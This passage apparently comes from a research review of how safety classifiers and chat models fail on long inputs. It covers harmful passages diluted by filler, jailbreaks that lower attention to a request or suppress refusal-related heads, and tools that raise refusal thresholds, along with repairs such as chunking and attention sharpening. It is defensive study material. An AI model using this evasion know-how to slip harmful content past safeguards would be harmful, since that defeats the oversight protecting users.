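These tests also require inference, as do some in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where typically no single message reveals the user's intent but the whole conversation can make it clear. OpenAI reports that Astra improved significantly on these multi-message tests and is also better at avoiding harmful actions as an agent. An improvement on such tests could come from better inference, better use of earlier messages, or both.

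OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When OpenAI trained a model to remember them better, the model stayed within its instructions for longer.

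## Fifteen safety classifiers and one harmful passage in a long text

A safety classifier only has to label a text, so its errors are easier to trace than an agent's.

### Picking harmful sentences from a list

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser used three small chat models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, as classifiers. They gave each model numbered lists of unrelated sentences, each list 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and asked for the numbers of the harmful sentences. The sentences were mostly social media posts and comments from three public collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments.

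When the models judged one sentence at a time, they flagged too many. Llama-3-8B caught 98% of the toxic sentences, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. When the sentences were in a list, it flagged fewer, roughly the right number, but often picked the wrong ones, and its recall was lower. This suggests that it had a higher threshold for flagging and was worse at telling toxic sentences from harmless ones.

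Adding harmless sentences lowered recall and precision (the share of flagged sentences that are harmful). Precision would fall even if the model judged each sentence as well as before, because more harmless sentences give more chances for false alarms. Both measures kept improving as the harmful share rose from 5% to 50%. The models' overall score peaked when about a quarter of the sentences were harmful, but only because the models mislabelled more of the harmless sentences beyond that point. The decline at high shares is therefore compatible with dilution.

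Recall also fell in longer lists. The models found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third of a list and least reliably in the last, although Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two of the three collections. Explicit harm was easier to find than implicit harm, both in lists and in single sentences. When Qwen2.5-7B judged offensive sentences one at a time, it caught 87% of the explicit ones and 59% of the implicit ones.

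### One passage in up to 32,768 words

For *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues tested purpose-built safety classifiers on much longer texts. They took harmful and harmless passages from 17 public safety tests and placed each one in Wikipedia text, at the start, the end or one of three points between. The resulting texts were 256 to 32,768 words long. Some passages were user prompts and others were model answers. The harmless ones included innocent questions containing alarming words, so the test can reveal a threshold shift.

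The researchers tested 13 classifiers, two of which each have a strict and a loose mode, giving 15 sets of results. On average, unsafe recall fell by 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts. The table shows eight of the 15, in percent.

| Classifier | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | False alarms, 256 words | False alarms, 32,768 words |
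|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 22.2 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4 | 63.3 | 44.5 | 18.5 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9 | 80.0 | 33.5 | 15.3 | 4.8 |
| NemotronReasoning-4B | 77.2 | 23.6 | 14.6 | 10.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, loose | 56.5 | 39.3 | 10.3 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 43.1 |
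| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 |

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, an open model from OpenAI, lost only 15 points. At the other extreme, ShieldGemma labelled every text of 16,384 words or more as safe. WildGuard did well on short texts but had lost most of its recall by 4,096 words. At 32,768 words, about 40% of its outputs did not follow the required format. Chen and colleagues counted such outputs as misses on harmful texts and false alarms on harmless ones, which explains most of WildGuard's 43%. A 32,768-word text is about 43,000 tokens, more than the roughly 32,000 that WildGuard's underlying model can process, but WildGuard had already lost most of its recall on texts far below that limit.

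Writing out reasons before the verdict did not reliably help. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and GuardReasoner, which both do this, came first and third on the longest texts, but NemotronReasoning also does it and missed 85% of the harmful passages. PolyGuard came second without writing out reasons. The comparison is rough because GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is five times the size of NemotronReasoning.

Classifiers also found harmful prompts more often at the very start or end of the text than in between, and the gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. In model answers, classifiers did best at every length when the harmful passage came first.

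Filler on the same subject as the harmful passage raised recall by 2 to 4 points compared with random filler. Gao and colleagues found the reverse with factual questions, where same-topic passages compete with the right answer and distracted models most. Text on a risky subject may instead make a safety classifier more likely to flag any text, harmful or not. Chen and colleagues report only recall for this comparison, so the increase could reflect a lower threshold for flagging rather than better recognition of harm.

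Recall also fell when the surrounding text was not from Wikipedia. In a test of six of the classifiers on 800 of the passages, it fell by 41 points when the passages were placed in chatbot conversations, 35 in computer code and 33 in Chinese text.

### Harmless filler compared with repetition

The table compares these results with Chen and colleagues' control, in which the harmful passage is repeated until it fills the text. The figures count each of the 13 classifiers once, using strict mode for those that offer a choice of modes.

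| | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Passage repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

If the two effects are additive, length accounts for about 18 of the 51 points and dilution for the other 33, or about two thirds. That split is approximate, because the repetition could hide some of the damage that length does or cause errors that ordinary long documents do not.

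Results within the main test also point to dilution. When the harmful passage made up at least half the text, classifiers caught 74% of harmful prompts and 84% of harmful answers. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 32% and 34%. Texts in which the harmful passage is a very small share also tend to be long, so this comparison alone does not rule out an effect of length.

### Lower sensitivity and a higher threshold

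Chen and colleagues call the decline one-sided because the classifiers missed more harmful texts while their average recall on harmless texts barely changed. They report the change in harmless recall as a fall of 1.3 points, but the figures in their table average to a rise of 1.3 points.

Although the overall average doesn't show it, false alarms fell in 11 of the 15 sets of results, by a mean of about 8 points. In each of the other four, at least 6% of the outputs on the longest texts were unreadable, and the researchers counted unreadable outputs on harmless texts as false alarms. So most classifiers flagged both harmful and harmless texts less often as the texts grew longer.

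The formulas for sensitivity and threshold show how much each changed. Chen and colleagues do not report these measures, but they follow from the recall and false alarm rates. For Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B in strict mode, the calculation is:

256 words: d′ = z(87.9%) − z(15.3%) = 1.17 + 1.03 = 2.2

32,768 words: d′ = z(33.5%) − z(4.8%) = −0.43 + 1.67 = 1.2

The threshold, c, rises from −0.1 to 1.0, a sharp shift towards "safe". As with the invented Classifier A, part of that rise occurs only because the harmful texts now look more harmless. But the false alarm rate also fell, so the cut-off moved relative to the harmless texts too. If false alarms had stayed at 15.3%, a d′ of 1.2 would have given a recall of about 59%. By this estimate, lower sensitivity accounts for about 29 of the 54 percentage points of recall lost, and the higher threshold for about 25.

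Dilution could cause both changes. Many of the harmless passages contain alarming words, and filler dilutes those words too. If filler makes every text look more like an ordinary encyclopedia article, harmful and harmless texts become harder to tell apart, and fewer texts of either kind score above a fixed cut-off. Irrelevant facts had a similar effect on judgements of David, the psychotherapy patient.

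The same calculation changes the comparison between classifiers. On the longest texts, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard caught 69% of the harmful passages and NemotronReasoning 15%, but their d′ values are 1.3 and 1.2. Leaving out GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's unreadable outputs would raise its d′ to about 1.7, assuming those outputs were equally common on harmful and harmless texts. Even then, much of the difference in recall comes from NemotronReasoning's higher threshold. PolyGuard has the second-highest recall but a d′ of only 0.8, because it also flags 22% of the harmless texts.

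An operator can change a threshold without retraining the classifier. *FlexGuard* (2026) gives the usual method for classifiers that answer "safe" or "unsafe". It converts the scores of the two words, s and u, into a probability:

p = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)

The classifier flags the text if p reaches a cut-off, which the operator chooses using labelled examples. Operators could choose a lower cut-off for long texts in the same way. For Qwen3Guard-Gen, this might recover up to 25 of the 54 lost points, but would also raise the false-alarm rate back to 15%. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

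Qwen3Guard's two modes work somewhat like two cut-offs. The model can label content safe, unsafe or "controversial", and strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe while loose mode counts it as safe (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*). On 256-word texts, switching modes changes recall by 31 points. The Qwen Team also found that doubling the proportion of safe examples in training made the model relabel some borderline content from unsafe to safe. A classifier's threshold therefore depends partly on the mix of examples its developers used.

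### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues then measured two quantities inside six of the classifiers, at the token where each one produces its verdict. The first was the share of attention on the harmful passage, averaged over all heads and layers. The second was the *margin*, the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe". The verdict is "unsafe" when the margin is positive.

As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the harmful passage's share of attention fell to between a third and a fifth of its starting value. The drop was much smaller than in the idealised head, where the request's share fell from 67% to 2%. Margins on harmful texts fell in all six classifiers, and in several they often fell below zero.

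In the repetition control, the passage's share of attention rose with length, and most margins held steady or increased slightly. Most of the 18 points of recall lost under repetition therefore probably came from the seven classifiers outside this group.

The researchers next calculated how closely the three measures moved together across the six classifiers and eight text lengths, which gives 48 data points.

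| Measures compared | Correlation | Correlation after removing the effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

These figures are consistent with less attention lowering the margin and a lower margin changing the verdict. If attention affected recall only through the margin, the correlation between attention and recall should be about 0.65 × 0.83, or 0.54. The measured correlation is 0.56.

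The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Margin and recall are almost bound to correlate, because the margin determines the verdict. The 48 points also come from only six classifiers, so a lasting difference between them, such as better training, could raise both attention and recall. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis removes the effect of length but not of other hidden causes.

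The 5% of attention heads with the most attention on the harmful passage supplied between 28% and 52% of the total attention on it. The researchers ranked heads by how much attention they gave to each word of the passage compared with each word of the filler, and looked for heads that ranked high at every text length. These selective heads are mostly in the middle and later layers.

Most of these heads were already selective before developers turned the underlying language models into safety classifiers, and the further training mainly strengthened them. This fits what Weng and colleagues found with probes in base models.

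### How much attention explains

Chen and colleagues also hid parts of harmful texts of 8,192 words or more from the classifiers. Hiding all the filler raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they hid the harmful passage and kept only an equal amount of random filler, the classifiers still flagged 24.0% of the texts. Shortening the text alone therefore made recall worse, so the gain came from keeping the harmful passage visible. The 24.0% rate also suggests that some "unsafe" verdicts on the full texts were not due to the passage.

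The starting figure of 47.8% is higher than in the main results, where the same six classifiers averaged about 40% at 16,384 words and 29% at 32,768. The researchers may have sampled or scored the texts differently in this test, so comparisons within it are safer than comparisons with the main results.

In another test, the researchers left the filler visible and multiplied the attention that the selective heads gave to the harmful passage.

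| Attention on the passage multiplied by | Gain in unsafe recall, selective heads | Change, same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 points | between −0.3 and −0.1 |
| 4 | 3.8 points | between −0.3 and −0.1 |
| 8 | 6.4 points | between −0.3 and −0.1 |

The steady increase, and its absence with random heads, is good evidence that these heads help the classifier reach the right verdict. But the effect is small. In Llama Guard 3, another of the six, the leading heads gave the passage about 9% of their attention on the longest texts. Multiplying that by eight and rescaling so that the weights again sum to one gives

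8 × 0.094 / (1 + 7 × 0.094) = 45%

Even a change that large restored only 6.4 points on average, while hiding the filler restored 22.4. So lost attention in these heads at the point of decision explains only a small part of the failure.

Attention elsewhere in the model may explain more. The intervention left at least 95% of the heads unchanged, and in the rest it changed only what the verdict token drew from the passage. Other tokens after the passage can also pass its meaning on to the verdict token, and filler may dilute what they draw from the passage too. Hiding the filler affects all these heads and tokens at once, and it also removes anything in the filler that counts as evidence for "safe".

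Part of the remaining loss may have a cause other than attention shares. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested five language models on mathematics, general knowledge and coding. They inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question, then checked separately whether the model could recite both exactly. With 30,000 tokens of text, Llama-3.1-8B could recite both for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy in answering was 24% lower than on the short versions.

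Accuracy fell by a similar amount when Du and colleagues blocked all attention to the irrelevant text. That text could no longer draw attention away from the facts, so dilution could not have caused the drop. Only the distance between the facts and the question had changed. Du and colleagues did not test safety, and the models they used are now old. Still, their result gives reason to expect that restoring attention would not fully restore a classifier's performance on long texts.

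### Judging the text in chunks

Splitting a long text and judging each piece separately makes the harmful passage a larger share of the piece that contains it. Meta's documentation for *Prompt Guard*, a classifier that detects attempts to override a model's instructions, recommends splitting prompts longer than the classifier's 512-token limit and scanning the segments in parallel.

Chen and colleagues tested chunks of 64, 128, 256 and 512 words and labelled the whole text unsafe if the classifier flagged any chunk. This amounts to max pooling, so harmless chunks cannot offset a harmful one. In the residents' minutes, a 15-word line about poison would make up about 6% of a 256-word chunk, compared with 0.1% of the whole document.

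At 32,768 words, splitting the text into 256-word chunks raised the six classifiers' average F1 from 40.2 to 78.1. F1 combines unsafe recall and precision into a score from 0 to 100. At 256 words, chunking slightly lowered the score because there was no dilution to undo.

The best chunk size depended on text length and the classifier. The researchers therefore used part of their data to choose a setting for each classifier, text length and type of passage, then tested those choices on the rest. They ran each classifier on the whole text first and tried the repair only if the verdict was "safe". The table gives this procedure's average results for the six classifiers, along with those for attention-head sharpening, the other repair.

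| | F1, all lengths | False alarm rate, all lengths | Tokens processed at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.9 | 16.9% | 1× |
| Chunking | 82.0 | 29.4% | 2.9× |
| Head sharpening | 76.4 | 21.9% | 1.8× |

Chunking costs more than a second reading, presumably because each chunk needs its own copy of the classifier's instructions.

F1 makes the trade-off look better than it would be in practice. Harmful texts made up 58% of the test, leaving relatively few harmless texts that could trigger a false alarm. Few real uploads are harmful, and a 29% false alarm rate would affect a large share of innocent users.

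The benefit of chunking also varied widely between classifiers. Across this test and four others, which included deliberate attacks and long model answers, chunking raised the average score of two Nemotron classifiers by 40 points. It raised Qwen3Guard-Gen's by less than 2 points and left PolyGuard's unchanged, although both had lost a good deal of recall on the longest texts.

### Why false alarms accumulate

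Every extra chunk is another chance for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability f, and its errors on different chunks are independent, it will wrongly flag a harmless text of N chunks with probability

F = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If a classifier has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each chunk, and false alarms are independent, its chance of at least one false alarm over 128 chunks is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or 72%. The table compares this calculation with the average false alarm rates that Chen and colleagues measured on texts of 32,768 words.

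| Chunk size | Number of chunks | Calculated, at 1% per chunk | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 words | 64 | 47% | 34.9% |
| 256 words | 128 | 72% | 45.4% |
| 128 words | 256 | 92% | 57.7% |
| 64 words | 512 | 99% | 75.5% |

The measured rates are lower partly because errors are not independent. With 256-word chunks, the false alarm rate was 14.2% for one chunk and 27.8% for 16, so each extra chunk had a little over a 1% chance of raising a new false alarm. At that rate, 128 chunks would give about 80%, but the measured rate was 45%. False alarms probably cluster in certain texts or certain classifiers, in which case further chunks mostly set off alarms where an earlier chunk already had.

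Chen and colleagues screened the filler with a set of safety classifiers and discarded every piece that any of them flagged, yet chunking still produced false alarms on nearly half of the longest harmless texts. Ordinary documents, which haven't been screened this way, might produce even more. If one long upload in 1,000 were harmful, a 45% false alarm rate would produce about 450 false flags for each true one, even if the classifier missed nothing. Anyone checking those flags by hand would be subject to the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare.

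Raising the threshold for each chunk would reduce false alarms but also recall. To keep the false-alarm rate for a whole text at 5% over 128 independent chunks, the rate per chunk would have to be about 0.04%. At that threshold, a classifier with Qwen3Guard-Gen's short-text d′ of 2.2 would catch only about 12% of harmful chunks. The actual trade-off should be better, because that d′ was measured on harmless passages that are harder to recognize as harmless than meeting minutes about parking.

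### Sharpening selected heads

The other repair works on the attention weights and leaves the text whole. In selected heads, Chen and colleagues divided every attention score by a number τ ("tau") between 0 and 1 before applying softmax:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

Dividing the scores by a τ of 0.5 doubles the gaps between them, so a lead of 3 points becomes 6. In the idealised head with 20 request tokens and 20,000 filler tokens, this would raise the request's share of attention from 2% to 29%.

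*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that lowering this number, known as the temperature, always makes the weights more concentrated. They concentrate on whatever already scores highest, so sharpening helps only in heads that favour the harmful passage over the filler. Chen and colleagues chose the selective heads for this reason, and also to avoid strengthening attention sinks. Gao and colleagues had found that sharpening attention made a language model worse at answering questions.

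At 32,768 words, the best setting sharpened 10% of the heads with τ at 0.5 and raised the average F1 from 40.2 to 56.2. Setting τ to 0.1 in the same heads gave a smaller gain, and on 256-word texts it reduced F1 from 82.7 without sharpening to 79.0.

Sharpening recovered much less than chunking on the longest texts, but it took less computation and raised fewer false alarms. Chunking works with almost any classifier, while sharpening needs access to the classifier's internal calculations, so a customer who can only send text to a company's classifier cannot use it.

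Sharpening lowered the false alarm rate on one set of long model answers from 24.9% to 15.8%. Because sharpening never withdraws an "unsafe" verdict, the improvement must have come from classifier outputs that were unreadable at first and became readable. Some of the benefit therefore comes from better formatting and has little to do with recognising harm.

### Harm that spans several chunks

Chunking works only if at least one chunk looks harmful on its own. It can miss even a single harmful sentence if a chunk boundary splits the sentence. A 15-word line has about a 5% chance of falling across a boundary between 256-word chunks, and about a 22% chance with 64-word chunks. Overlapping chunks would prevent this but would require more computation and create more chances for a false alarm.

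A harder case arises when the harm depends on two distant passages. A question about toxic garden plants is innocent by itself, but not if the user wrote twenty pages earlier about wanting to hurt a neighbour. Context can also make a passage harmless, as when a threat turns out to be a quotation in a news report. Ghorbanpour and Fraser similarly object that judging a text one sentence at a time ignores how harmful content interacts with the text around it. Chen and colleagues' test cannot measure this loss of context, because each harmful passage was harmful by itself and the filler was either unrelated or on the same subject.

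*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives some evidence of the loss in another kind of detector. kNNGuard compares a language model's activations at the last token of a prompt with stored activations from 100 labelled examples, and scores the prompt by the examples it most resembles. Ronchetti measured how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, which doesn't depend on a threshold; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With two small models and naturally long prompts, this rate fell from 0.74 for prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.55 for those above 1,000.

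Much of that fall came from comparing long prompts with short examples. Using long examples raised the score to 0.72. Ronchetti then took a reading at every 256th token and averaged the two highest, which raised the score to 0.83. Using only the highest gave 0.815. These readings come from one pass through the model, and each can reflect everything earlier in the prompt, so they lose less context than separate chunks do.

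The same method failed at checking whether an answer agreed with a source text. For inputs above 1,000 tokens, the score fell from 0.61 to 0.56 when Ronchetti used readings from throughout the input. The answer came at the end, so the earlier readings were taken before the model reached the claim it had to check.

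## Models that register harm and answer anyway

A chatbot that answers a line about poisoning a neighbour may have misunderstood it, or may have registered the harm without refusing. Researchers can look for the difference in open models, whose activations anyone can record.

### Probing the prompts a model answered

Researchers train a probe on a model's activations at one layer and one token, then apply it to harmful prompts that the model answered. A low score suggests that the model misread the prompt, and a high score suggests that the failure came after the model registered the harm.

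Many studies use a very simple probe, the difference between two averages:

v = (average activations on harmful prompts) − (average activations on harmless prompts)

Researchers call v the *harm direction* and score a new prompt by taking the dot product of v with the model's activations on that prompt. They can find a *refusal direction* similarly, for example by comparing prompts the model refused with prompts it answered.

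Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at two tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations for harmful requests the model answered resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the last token of the whole input, just before the answer, they resembled those for harmless requests it answered.

A follow-up experiment tested whether the harm and refusal directions have different effects. An added question asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. Adding the harm direction to the activations for a harmless instruction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No", even though the same change makes models refuse harmless requests.

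In an ordinary prompt, only a few formatting tokens separate the end of the instruction from the start of the answer. In the residents' minutes, roughly 6,500 tokens about drains and parking come between the line on page 27 and the answer. A harm signal at that line would have to persist across those tokens to affect whether the model answers.

### From recognition to refusal

Weng and colleagues traced the steps between recognition and refusal. In all 36 models they tested, probes could read harmfulness more easily from the output of attention than from the output of the MLPs, especially in early layers. To locate refusal, they calculated how strongly the activations at each point favoured refusal words over compliance words:

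R = ln Σ exp(scores of refusal words) − ln Σ exp(scores of compliance words)

An MLP's contribution is R after it acts minus R before. Training a base model into an assistant concentrated these contributions near the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers supplied 23% of the MLPs' push towards refusal in the median base model and 64% in the median assistant.

The researchers tested the connection on 100 pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts. They copied attention outputs from each harmful prompt into the model's run on its harmless counterpart, at the token just before the answer. They then repeated this while fixing the outputs of selected later MLPs at their original values. The table shows how many of the 100 harmless prompts each model refused with reasoning switched off.

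| Model | Unchanged | Harmful prompt's attention outputs copied in | Same, with later MLPs held to their original outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In three of the models, information carried by attention could cause a refusal, and most of that effect depended on later MLPs. The exact choice of MLPs mattered more in some models than in others. In Gemma4-12B, the selected MLPs blocked 82% of the effect on R and a random set of later ones blocked 74%, but in Qwen3-8B the figures were 65% and 30%. The intervention did nothing in Qwen3.5-9B and had little effect on refusals in any model with reasoning switched on.

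In six models that reason before answering, the refusal signal stayed weak during the reasoning and rose sharply just before the answer. Harmfulness was readable throughout, but less clearly in the middle of the reasoning. Weng and colleagues suggest that the content of the reasoning dilutes the harm signal there without removing it.

### Two patterns of failure

Weng and colleagues gave each prompt a score for recognition of harm, using probes on attention outputs, and another for how strongly the MLPs pushed towards refusal. Prompts from the most successful jailbreak they tested scored low on both, while those from two others scored low mainly on the push towards refusal. Harmless prompts that models wrongly refused had higher recognition scores than those they answered, and usually a stronger push towards refusal too.

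The researchers used both scores to decide whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both to a prompt. Across eight models, this cut the rate of harmful answers to previously successful jailbreaks from 96% to 35%, and the rate of refusals on harmless prompts that the models had previously refused from 89% to 56%. Adding the safety reminder to every prompt reduced harmful answers to 30% but left mistaken refusals at 85%. Either score alone worked less well than both together, which suggests that they carry different information.

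How to classify a particular failure is less certain. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, studied one of the same jailbreaks as Weng and colleagues and found almost the opposite pattern, with a weak harm signal and an active refusal signal. The results may differ because Chua, Wu and colleagues measured harmfulness at the end of the instruction, while Weng and colleagues measured it just before the answer. Differences in the models and layers studied may also contribute.

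Chua and colleagues also took readings during the first 32 tokens of the answer. Harmfulness was readable there even when it had not been in the prompt, but the model had already begun to comply. This is weak evidence that the model understood the request, because by then it was writing openly harmful text. Readings from the answer could still matter for long documents, because a harmful answer restates the harm without the distractor text that surrounded the request.

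One defence trains a model so that its harm and refusal signals rise together, in the prompt and in the answer. In two models, it cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks to less than a quarter of the original, without increasing refusals of harmless requests. The tests did not include long harmless texts.

### Skipping one layer

Some systems save computation by letting each token skip some of a model's layers. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) found that this can weaken refusals. On one set of jailbreak prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers 8% of the time, compared with 42% for a layer-skipping version. Running every layer while the model processed the prompt lowered the rate to 10%, but running every layer only while it wrote the answer lowered it to 36%.

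Li and Harris trained probes at each of the 32 layers. At layer 16, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one about 95% of the time. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 scored as harmful at layer 20 but still received a harmful answer.

The researchers tested whether later layers affected the outcome by skipping or restoring one layer while the model processed the prompt. Skipping a layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and restoring a layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change. This suggests that a single later layer can change the outcome after harm has become readable, but rarely does so.

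Li and Harris also trained a system to account for safety when choosing which layers to skip. It reduced harmful answers from 42% to 30%, still well above the full model's 8%.

### Making a tool visible

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the harmful AgentHarm tasks, first as ordinary conversation and then with tools that could carry them out. In one condition, the researchers showed the model the tools but instructed it to reply in words. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models.

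| Model | Conversation only | Tools visible, reply in words | Told to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Refusals fell in all eight models as soon as the tools were visible. That drop accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall, depending on the model.

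Information about harmfulness changed much less. With a harm direction fitted to each setting, a harmful request in Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than a harmless one 95% of the time in conversation and 89% of the time with tools. A direction fitted to conversation also separated harmful from harmless tool prompts in every model, though usually less well.

Models refused most requests in conversation, but when they had tools, they refused only those with higher harm scores. The difference in refusal rates at the same score was greatest for requests with low scores. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that the tools raised the threshold for refusing. However, equal scores may not mean that the models recognized the harm equally well, because adding tools shifted the activations in many directions, including ones unrelated to harm.

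A tool changes what the model can do, so it is not distractor text. But its description adds text to the prompt, and none of the five conditions added the same amount of irrelevant text. Some of the fall could therefore come from the extra text. The researchers also counted compliance differently in the two settings. They relied on another model's judgement for conversation and on the tool calls themselves for the tool condition.

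### Less attention to the request

These studies found information about harm in models that failed to refuse. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) found in *Attention Slipping* that models also gave less attention to the harmful request when jailbreaks succeeded. For each attention head, they added up the attention from the last input token to the request, then divided this total by the total for the same request with no added text. As a jailbreak took effect in Gemma2-9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 to 0.3. The other three models they tested showed the same pattern.

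The added text was always 60 tokens long, so a growing amount of filler could not have caused the fall. In the formula for the idealised head, n stayed the same and the gap in scores, g, shrank. The researchers also replaced parts of the added text with a meaningless placeholder. The more they replaced, the more attention the request received and the less often the jailbreak worked, which also suggests that the text's content mattered rather than its length.

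Hu and colleagues' defence, *Attention Sharpening*, uses the temperature change that Chen and colleagues later applied to selected heads in safety classifiers. It concentrates the attention the model gives to the prompt without changing the total. Hu's team tested it on jailbreak prompts that had all worked without a defence.

| Model | Jailbreaks that still worked | Answer quality without defence | Answer quality with defence |
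|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 79.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 79.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 28% | 87.1 | 84.4 |

Answer quality is the percentage of ordinary prompts on which a judge preferred the model's answer to an older model's. The defence needed no extra computing time or memory, but on average about half the jailbreaks still worked. With even sharper attention, it blocked more jailbreaks but lowered answer quality further.

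Hu and colleagues give two possible reasons for the improvement. The sharper attention may fall on the harmful request and restore the refusal, or it may fall on the surrounding text, so that the model misses the request and produces nothing harmful. Both outcomes would count as successes for the defence. The results do not show how often each happened, so they are weak evidence that lost attention caused the original failures.

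### Heads that keep the signal

A model can attend less to a request and still carry a readable signal of harm if its attention heads respond differently from one another. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) measured how much each attention head in two Llama models contributed to the refusal direction. They compared harmful requests the models refused with jailbreak versions of those requests that the models answered.

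In Llama-3-8B, 21 attention heads, mostly in early layers, contributed less under the jailbreaks, while 17, mostly in the middle layers, contributed more. Another 80 clearly separated harmful from harmless prompts and changed little. Suppressing eight of the early heads made the model answer 95% of the requests it had previously refused, but suppressing randomly chosen heads had little effect. The early heads can therefore affect refusal while other heads still carry information about the harm.

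Both findings can hold, since Hu and colleagues' median can fall while a minority of heads keep a strong signal. The two studies also measured different things. A head's contribution depends on the attention weight of each token, αⱼ, and on what that token adds, cⱼ:

s = Σⱼ αⱼcⱼ

For example, suppose the request gets 67% of a head's attention and contributes 3, while the surrounding text contributes 0. The total is 2.0. With enough filler to cut the request's share to 2%, the total falls to 0.06. But the total can also fall if the request keeps its 67% share and the surrounding text contributes −4:

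0.67 × 3 − 0.33 × 4 = 0.69

Yin and colleagues found an effect of this second kind. The jailbreak text suppressed some attention heads and strengthened others, while the words of the request contributed about equally to both groups. Harmless filler, such as pages about drains, should do little of either, so it may affect these heads differently.

The remaining signal was also weaker. Under jailbreaks, average activity in the middle layers was 72% of its level for plain harmful requests in Llama-3-8B and 56% in Llama-2-7B. Yin and colleagues measured this activity along the refusal direction, so treating it as recognition of harm is an interpretation. They had only 176 pairs of prompts for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B, because few of their jailbreaks worked.

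### What a readable signal proves

A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's answer. For example, a model might represent a document's subject because that helps it predict the next word, and a probe could use the subject to guess whether the prompt is harmful. The interventions by Zhao and colleagues and by Weng and colleagues are better evidence, since changing the signal changed the model's answers. They show that the model can use such information, but not that it did so in a particular failure.

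A probe may also detect something other than harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined harm directions in 75 separately trained models, taking readings at the last token of the instruction. In 71 of them, the readings depended largely on what that token was. If the harmful examples in a test tend to end in a full stop and the harmless ones in a question mark, a probe could learn the punctuation. Using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that end the same way would reduce this problem.

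A probe trained on short prompts can fail on long ones because the activations differ, even if the model still recognises the harm. Ronchetti found that giving kNNGuard long examples for comparison recovered much of the lost accuracy. Google DeepMind faced a similar problem with the probes it built to detect misuse of Gemini.

Most of the experiments described here used jailbreaks, tools or skipped layers and did not vary the amount of harmless filler. They show that a model can fail to refuse a request even when the harm is detectable in the model's internal state, but they don't measure how often this happens in a long document.

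### Testing recognition with filler

A direct test would place pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests in increasing amounts of harmless text. Hadeliya and colleagues already measured refusals and task completion under padding, so researchers could add probes to that design. They would train the probes on texts of the same length and apply them at the request's tokens, just before the answer and during the answer. They would also ask the model to restate the request, to check whether the model had found it.

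Filling the text with copies of the request, as Chen and colleagues did with harmful passages, would help separate the effect of length from that of dilution. Testing harmless requests that the model sometimes refuses would show whether its threshold for refusing had shifted.

The researchers could then copy activations from the short version of a harmful prompt into the long version, at a middle layer and the token just before the answer. If the model refused again, the long text had probably weakened the harm signal before that layer. If it still answered, the failure was more likely in the later layers.

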